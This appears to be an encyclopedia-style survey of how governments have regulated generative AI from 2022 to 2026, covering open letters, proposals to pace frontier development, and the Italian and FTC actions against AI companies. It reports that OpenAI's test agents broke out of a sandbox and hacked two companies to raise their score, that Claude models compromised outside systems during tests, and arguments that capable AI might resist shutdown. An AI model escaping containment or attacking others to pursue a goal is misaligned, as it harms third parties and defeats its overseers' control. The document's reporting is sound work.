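# Government regulation of generative AI: present harms and catastrophic risks

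## Generative AI and the two kinds of danger

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Since then, governments have heard warnings about two kinds of danger. The first is harm that people already suffer, such as fake sexual images, fraud, unfair hiring software and injury to children. The second is disasters that more capable systems might cause, up to human extinction. Legislators have written laws to address each kind, and much of the argument over AI regulation is about which should take priority.

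### What the technology is

Most older AI systems did one job each. Engineers collected examples of the job, labeled them by hand and trained a model on them, then started over for the next job. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes a model that found brain tumors well in scans from one medical center but much less well in similar scans from another.

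The developers of ChatGPT and its rivals start instead with an enormous body of text, images or other data, without a single task in mind. They run it through a neural network, which consists of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or weights. The network makes a prediction (in a language model, which piece of text comes next), and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a vast number of rounds, the weights hold patterns general enough for translation, programming or summarizing a contract. The developer then refines the model with further training and builds it into software that people can use. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science commissioned by governments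 after a 2023 summit. Few companies can afford that. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten in the United States.

EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Recital 99 of the EU AI Act gives large generative models as a typical example, so in practice the two terms largely overlap.

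ChatGPT is a product built on a model, and two other companies could use the same model to sell a tutoring app and a tool for screening job applicants. The company that trains the model is its developer ("provider" in EU law), and the company or person that puts it to use is the deployer. Laws on generative AI are hard to write partly because the developer, the deployer or the user may be at fault when something goes wrong.

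Policy writers also usually call the strongest models at any given time "frontier models." US officials used the term "dual-use foundation model" in a 2023 executive order, and EU legislators chose "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk." According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, all three terms are meant to describe the same top tier of models, but they are not synonyms.

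### How it reached governments so fast

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*). Analysts at the bank UBS made this rough estimate using web-traffic data. TikTok took about nine months to reach the same mark and Instagram two and a half years (ITIF, 2023, *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's*). By late 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to one of OpenAI's product leads in an interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI*).

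Earlier AI had mostly reached people indirectly, such as when a bank scored a loan or an employer sorted applications, and few of those people saw it work. Anyone with a browser, including legislators, could try ChatGPT, which probably mattered as much as the number of users.

The European Union was also already working on an AI law. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by purpose, from banned uses through "high-risk" and "limited-risk" ones to uses with no special duties. The high-risk list named specific uses, such as biometric identification and running critical infrastructure, and the proposal mentioned chatbots only as needing minimal transparency, as Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* noted in March 2023. A chatbot that can draft a cover letter or a phishing email has no single purpose, so it had no obvious place in the scheme.

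The European Parliament was still deliberating on the AI Act when ChatGPT launched, and on June 14, 2023, six and a half months later, it adopted a version with provisions for general-purpose systems. The launch made the question of how to treat such systems more urgent, but MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* records that member states were debating it before then.

### Present harm, catastrophic risk and existential risk

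A present harm is damage that AI systems already in use demonstrably cause to identifiable people or groups. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which an AI system hurt someone or nearly did, and lists car crashes, leaks of personal data and biased lending as typical harms. Generative AI has added new kinds of harm. Gstrein and colleagues report that lawyers in the United States and South Africa have filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. Criminals use the technology for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people made without their consent. Bengio and colleagues say that these crimes are well documented but that systematic data on how common they are remain scarce.

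Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI contributes to mass death or very large-scale damage. The threshold is a matter of choice. Grey and Segerie set it at dangers that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but from which humanity can still recover, and they give the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as historical examples. Legislators have set far lower thresholds. A 2024 California bill, for instance, included certain events that caused more than $500 million in damage.

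Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Toby Ord includes an irreversible collapse of civilization and an inescapable dystopia. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to reserve the term mainly for extinction, because that is what people arguing about AI usually mean. Ord's definition would cover a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, but the narrower one would not.

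Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes by which AI might lead to extinction. The first is through accidents and deliberate misuse, especially to make weapons. In 2022, researchers showed that an AI system built to design medicines could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any known.

The second route does not require anyone to intend harm. People find it hard to specify what they want from a machine, so a very capable system might pursue a goal that its makers did not intend. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more resources, which gives it a reason to resist correction or shutdown. If it could also out-plan the people trying to correct it, they might never regain control. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops at December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the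 capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision.

People on both sides of the debate confuse these terms. Swoboda and colleagues cite two critics of the warnings: the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without noting the shifts, and the executive Aidan Gomez, who treats "existential threats," "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as one thing. Among those who give the warnings, Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic," "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms in a 2023 article, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues never say how "catastrophic" differs from "existential" in their well-known overview of catastrophic AI risks. As a result, a reader who thinks extinction far-fetched may dismiss a bill about $500 million of damage, although the case for that bill does not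 depend on extinction.

The phrase "AI safety" has two meanings. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that researchers often define the field as work on catastrophes from future systems, which treats bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. They argue for a simpler definition that includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, with each project judged on its merits.

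### Time, size and certainty

People usually contrast "near-term" or "real" harms with "long-term" or "speculative" ones. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) took definitions from earlier writing on AI and showed that they mixed up how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how sure anyone is of them and how extreme they are. The first two are both about time, so there are three separate questions to ask about any danger: when it comes, how large it is and how certain it is.

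The answers do not line up. Here are five dangers, with evidence from Bengio and colleagues, Gstrein and colleagues and Grey and Segerie.

| Danger | When? | How large? | How certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases in court filings | Already happening | One lawsuit at a time | Courts have seen it |
| Sexual images made without consent | Already happening | One victim at a time, total unknown | Well documented, poorly counted |
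| Cyberattacks with AI help | Already happening | From one firm to, at worst, a country's financial system | Attackers use AI; whether it helps them more than defenders is unclear |
| Help for a novice making a biological weapon | Possibly already | Mass death | Several developers could not rule it out in 2025 |
| Loss of control over AI | Unknown | Up to extinction | Rests on laboratory tests, modeling and theory |

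Only the last row fits the popular picture of a distant, enormous and speculative danger. The worry about biological weapons concerns models already on sale, though people commonly treat it as a future danger too. Small harms can also be uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence of increased loneliness among a small share of the people who use AI companion apps. And a harm can begin today and last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether unjust decisions by current algorithms could make inequality permanent, a question that neither camp had claimed as its own when they wrote.

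Confusing the questions also leads people to rebut claims their opponents didn't make. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of a dispute over the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about how large the danger from superhuman AI could be. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni responded with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never said they would come soon.

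Certainty is the hardest of the three for a legislature. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. Waiting to regulate a biased hiring tool harms people, but courts can compensate the victims and legislators can amend the rule. Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that this difference is no reason to separate one field of research from another, but it does affect how much proof a lawmaker should ask for.

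### Where a law can act

A law can regulate AI's use, its output, the model or the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish uses, models and companies. Output should be a separate category because a rule about content can apply regardless of which model produced it.

EU law regulates some AI systems by their use. Systems for hiring or for deciding welfare claims are high-risk, so they must go through a conformity assessment (a check against the law's requirements) and meet standards for data quality and transparency (Berkman Klein Center, *EU AI Act*, 2023). The same law also regulates some output, such as deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Its requirements for deepfakes are much lighter, mainly that people should know the content is fake.

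Other duties apply to a model no matter how people use it. The EU places extra duties on the most advanced general-purpose models because of "systemic risk," which the European Commission explains as large-scale harm, such as from a model that lowers the barriers to chemical or biological weapons. (Bengio and colleagues use the same phrase for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as job losses.) Finally, a law can target companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose rules for any developer whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds a set amount, regardless of which models it is training.

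The choice among these has been contentious. Late in the negotiations over the EU law, France, Germany and Italy wanted to regulate applications but not the underlying technology, a position that one member of the European Parliament called "a declaration of war," according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*. Supporters of regulating use say it leaves developers free to experiment, while supporters of regulating models say their approach spares the many businesses that only use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulating use leaves developers free, since a business facing heavy compliance costs may not buy the product, which also affects the developer.

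Rules about how AI is used tend to suit present harms, while rules about models and their developers tend to suit catastrophic risks. A hiring tool does its damage when an employer uses it, so a rule about use will cover it. Someone seeking help with a nerve agent will not obey such a rule, so a legislature worried about that has to regulate the model or its developer. But rules about models can also address present harms. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, described the Parliament's plan for general-purpose models as a way to deal with problems such as language bias early in development, before anyone knew what the final product would be.

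### Main events, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and in May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, in November. The EU published its AI Act on July 12, 2024. That September Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In July 2026 Illinois joined California and New York, the other two states that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts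 as having laws on safety frameworks for frontier AI.

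## Open letters and public warnings since 2023

### The pause letter

The first of the warnings, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one in the original ChatGPT. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the pause had to be "public and verifiable," and that governments should impose a moratorium if companies would not agree to a pause quickly. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio signed. The letter eventually had more than 31,000 signatures, though ITPro reported in *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* that some of the people listed in the first days denied having signed.

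The Future of Life Institute called for a limited pause. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that companies could keep selling their existing systems and continue other research. The signatories also made requests that did not depend on a pause. According to Fortune (2023), they wanted governments to make companies liable for harm from AI, spend more on safety research and set up regulators dedicated to AI.

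The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, widely known as "Stochastic Parrots." Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied within days. They agreed with some of the smaller proposals, such as watermarks to help people identify synthetic media. But they thought the letter's talk of powerful digital minds was hype that distracted from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and take responsibility for their products' output. A six-month pause would have done little about any of this, since every product already on the market would have kept running.

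No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. The British government published a white paper on AI the day ITPro reported the letter, promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" in favor of an approach that could adapt as the technology changed.

### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post from the same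 day, notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

The sentence is not addressed to anyone and contains no request, which probably explains how the heads of the three companies could sign it. A signatory might favor a ban, a licensing system or just more research, and a government could agree with the sentence without acting on it.

President Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Park summit followed that autumn. Both addressed severe dangers from the most capable models, though neither stopped a training run. It is unclear how much the statement influenced either, because governments were also reacting to ChatGPT.

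### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement with a much stronger demand, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence," which usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right.

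The 2023 pause would have ended after six months unless someone extended it, but this ban would have no end date. People who wanted to build superintelligence would have to persuade both scientists and the public before they could start. Existing chatbots would not be affected. The ban would be hard to apply because developers don't label their projects as superintelligence, so a regulator would have to decide which ordinary-looking projects counted as attempts to build it. No government has adopted the ban.

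### The Hugging Face incident and "Pacing the Frontier"

Until 2026 most of the pressure for a slowdown came from outside the leading companies. That began to change in June, when Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code and could propose research directions. Anthropic thought AI might soon be able to design its own successors, each better at designing AI than the last, a process known as recursive self-improvement. An Anthropic co-founder wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development," according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*.

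On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed environment where the company was testing their skill at cyberattacks. The agents reached the open internet and, to try to raise their test score, hacked into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face (which hosts AI models and data for developers). Axios reported the incident in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had compromised the systems of three organizations during its own tests, after a configuration error gave the models internet access, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

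The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. It showed that a system can attack strangers while pursuing an assigned goal, and that a leading company can fail to contain it. It is not evidence that AI systems want power for its own sake, because the agents were pursuing a score that people had set as their goal. Altman, until then one of the strongest advocates of rapid AI development, said that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused its own model training. Axios reported that he told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

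On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They said that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They did not mention Hugging Face, and Anthropic had made a similar request in June, so the idea predates the incident, although the incident gave people a reason to take the idea seriously.

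The letter opened with 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 on August 2. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Amodei, several of his co-founders and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Hardly anyone from Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The post also reproduces an early tally by the researcher Andrew Trask, who used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

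### A pause now or the means to slow down later

The employees asked for a way to slow down if necessary, which The Decoder described as the ability to hit the brakes, but did not ask anyone to actually slow down.

Anyone who asks for a pause has to argue that the danger is already close enough to justify one, while asking for the means to slow down only requires thinking that a slowdown might someday be necessary. Dean Ball, who had co-written the proposal to regulate AI companies by their research spending and now worked at OpenAI, signed although he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. He thought it negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Leo Gao, who probably would not have signed the same call for a pause as Ball, signed because he believed that humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

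The case for preparing early is that the tools for slowing AI development take too long to build in the week after a disaster. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes the steps involved. Companies would first have to agree on what to slow, which could be the capabilities of their models, the computing power they spend or the share of it that goes to developing new systems. Someone would then have to check that they were complying. The government would also have to remove legal obstacles, since rivals who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, and write the agreement into law so that no company could walk away from it.

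Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would very likely kill everyone, accused the employees of "softpedaling." He objected especially to the phrase "To realize AI's potential," because it treats AI as a good thing that needs some extra care. He also thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean recent security breaches, while many signatories had human extinction in mind. thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was acceptable in exchange for so many signatures.

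A more practical gap is that the letter doesn't specify what would require governments to act, so a government could spend years developing tools without ever having to use them. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when the tests find them. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The 2023 calls for a moratorium proposed a pause of fixed length that wasn't tied to tests, which might have been too short to address a real danger or unnecessary if there was none.

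Amodei later argued that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models could not yet act on their own or deceive anyone effectively, he argued, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument against the six-month pause but a much weaker one against the 2023 letter's other requests, since dedicated regulators with three years' experience would have been useful in the summer of 2026.

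### Who asked for a slowdown in September 2026

By September some people were asking for slower AI development as well as preparation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer." *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also wrote to the laboratories, whose employees were appealing to the federal government. In their letter, posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

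Days after Pachocki's statement, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, suggesting that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities." Employees had left AI companies with warnings before, but this resignation stood out for the response from inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, said publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits the resignation with bringing these worries to a mainstream audience.

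That Saturday, September 12, Amodei (2026) published his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet by controlling a vast network of hijacked computers. He offered this as a worry rather than a measured forecast, but it was unusually specific for the head of an AI company.

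Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators could check safety practices and report incidents. He noted that banks already work with supervisors from their regulators in much this way, and said Anthropic would take this step whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He thought that an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

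Altman said that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support, although Musk expected research to continue at the same speed and thought companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Company leaders were now calling for a slowdown, as the companies' critics had three and a half years earlier.

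Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf did not think an industry in that position should police itself. Amodei had asked for government involvement in all three steps, so the two may have disagreed less than the title suggests. In September, though, the only step under way was the one companies could take by themselves.

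### The answers from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown within a day. He told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins," and that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. On social media he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium and wanted technology companies to take the lead on safety, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, sided with the president. Trump told Huang's conference audience by telephone that the warnings were "a hoax," as The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

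David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, replied more sharply that if the unreleased models really were that frightening, the companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He also suspected their motives, as do the industry's critics on the left. His main point is partly right, since nothing stops a company from delaying its own model, but one company's caution does less good if its competitors carry on. Leicht and Singer estimate that an agreement would barely reduce the risk if a single major developer stayed outside it.

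Beijing objected to different parts of the essay. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which he believed could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years." A spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition," and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook," according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, thought Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back, according to *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), a Global Times article carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

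Trump refused, but later that month his administration and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that did not include slowing down.

### The proposed waiting period

Amodei gave more detail on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He also wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

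The most concrete proposal was Amodei's, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to improve future models. Without a wait, a company can immediately use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one. If each model is a better researcher than the last, the time between generations shrinks. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen later, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

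If a company takes 180 days to go from one model to the next, a 14-day wait would add at most 8% to that interval and a 90-day wait at most 50%. If AI help cut the interval to 30 days, the 14-day wait would add up to 47%, and the 90-day wait could make the interval four times as long. The actual delays could be shorter because staff could keep working with the older model during the wait. The rule therefore works as Amodei wants, with little effect while progress is slow and a large effect if progress accelerates sharply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

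Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems.

In a critique of the second essay, thezvi welcomed much of it but asked what Amodei would say about a pause that included everyone. Fear that authoritarian states would get ahead is a reason to reject a pause by one country or company, but not a joint pause. Amodei's other grounds, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would apply even to a joint pause, but thezvi found no real argument in the essay for the claim about safety. The blogger also reported that the embedded evaluators were not getting all the access they had been promised, partly because the companies had trade secrets to protect.

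### Can one country slow down alone?

Most of the opposition in Washington argues that if the United States slows down and China does not, China will take the lead, and the world will face the same dangerous technology controlled by an authoritarian government. WSVN's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that Trump sees winning as part of the answer to the dangers.

How much a delay would hurt the United States depends on how long it lasts and how far ahead the country is. Alberto thinks China is too far behind to threaten American dominance, while KPBS reported that Chinese models are, by some measures, just as capable as American ones. If the lead is many months, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would not erase it, but a two-year delay might. The argument is therefore a reason to avoid a long American pause, but it has little bearing on a short one or on a safety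 requirement that takes a few weeks to meet.

The employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledges that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It concludes that the world needs tools for slowing down together.

Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would prefer both slowing down to both racing, but each does best by racing while the other holds back. So both race, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Since each side gains by breaking a promise to slow down, a promise alone isn't enough, and an agreement would need inspections and some penalty for cheating.

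But the race may not be a true prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that races alone wins something. If the danger is that people lose control of the AI, the winner suffers along with everyone else, and a government that believed this would not want to race alone. It would only need to be confident that the other side had slowed down too, so inspections might be enough. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, expected that no nation would win such a race. Trump, who said that robots were not going to take over the world, evidently thinks there is something to win. The disagreement over China is therefore largely about how likely a loss of control is.

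Verification is the weak point in the case for an agreement. Singer calls the science "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Nobody has shown that one government can reliably check how fast another is improving its models. Amodei's plan is also difficult because he wants to restrict China's access to chips and still win its cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would even look like under those conditions. Amodei answers that a larger lead gives American companies time to be careful whether or not China agrees. That is a reasonable fallback, but pursuing it probably makes an agreement harder to reach.

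China's position may not be fixed. Its objections in September were mostly about containment, and in the same week its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his own warning about AI in hostile hands. Singer thinks Beijing could change its mind if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The White House has since announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. The hotline would let each government tell the other about an accident, but would not let either check how fast the other is developing AI.

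## Using existing law against AI companies

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy about a week after the date on the pause letter. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people there. The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law from 2016, as the AI Act was still more than a year from publication. Regulators and lawyers elsewhere have since tried consumer protection law, product liability and, in November 2026, a California statute on unfair business practices.

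### Italy and ChatGPT

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of personal data and must tell people about that use. OpenAI had trained its models on text containing information about people who had never used ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began looking into this after a bug on March 20, 2023 let some users see the titles of other users' conversations, according to PPC Land.

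The emergency order followed ten days later. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds for it. OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data. It had no proper legal basis for training on that data. ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but the company did not check users' ages. The GDPR lets an authority restrict processing during an investigation, so the Garante did not have to show that ChatGPT had injured anyone.

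The Garante's order, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven by the end of April to get the ban lifted. It had to explain publicly how it used personal data for training, let anyone, customer or not, object to that use, and correct false information about people, or delete it if correction was technically impossible. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to rely on consent or on "legitimate interest," which allows some uses without consent if the company's reasons outweigh the effect on people. It also had to ask users their age. The other two conditions, a plan for verifying ages and a publicity campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

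ChatGPT returned on April 28, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023). The regulator had got OpenAI to change its practices in 29 days, which is very fast by regulatory standards. But the changes were mostly notices, forms and an age question that a child could answer falsely, and the company did not have to retrain the model.

The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. It announced the fine that December, as reported in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, started training before identifying a legal basis, given people too little information, failed to check ages and not run the campaign demanded in 2023.

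OpenAI appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the entire decision on March 18, 2026. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), addresses only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante had no authority to decide the case.

The GDPR has a "one-stop shop," under which a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country of its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. On February 15, 2024, the Irish authority recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment. The Garante had opened its penalty proceedings three weeks earlier and needed another nine months to finish them. It argued that it could still punish violations that were already complete by February 2024, and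 sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The court held instead that authority is determined on the day of the final decision, so the Garante should have handed over everything.

Whether OpenAI broke the law therefore remains undecided. ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged violations. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), find the court's reasoning unpersuasive and doubt that Ireland can act on conduct from before its authority began. The failure to report the breach is the hardest violation for Ireland to pursue, because the GDPR's 72-hour deadline passed on about March 23, 2023, the day before the Irish subsidiary came into existence. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court.

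If the judgment stands, a foreign company can launch in Europe first and choose its regulator later, provided it does so before any authority reaches a final decision. The court noted, however, that national authorities can still take urgent provisional measures like Italy's, even against a company based in another EU country.

### The Federal Trade Commission and companion chatbots

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its closest equivalent to the Garante is the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

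In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to send orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character Technologies, about chatbots that act as friends or confidants. It asked how the companies test these products for harm, limit children's use of them and handle what users tell them. Lennett (2025) explains in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* that such orders let the agency study an industry without bringing a case against anyone. At this stage the companies only have to answer the questions, without the agency having to prove anything.

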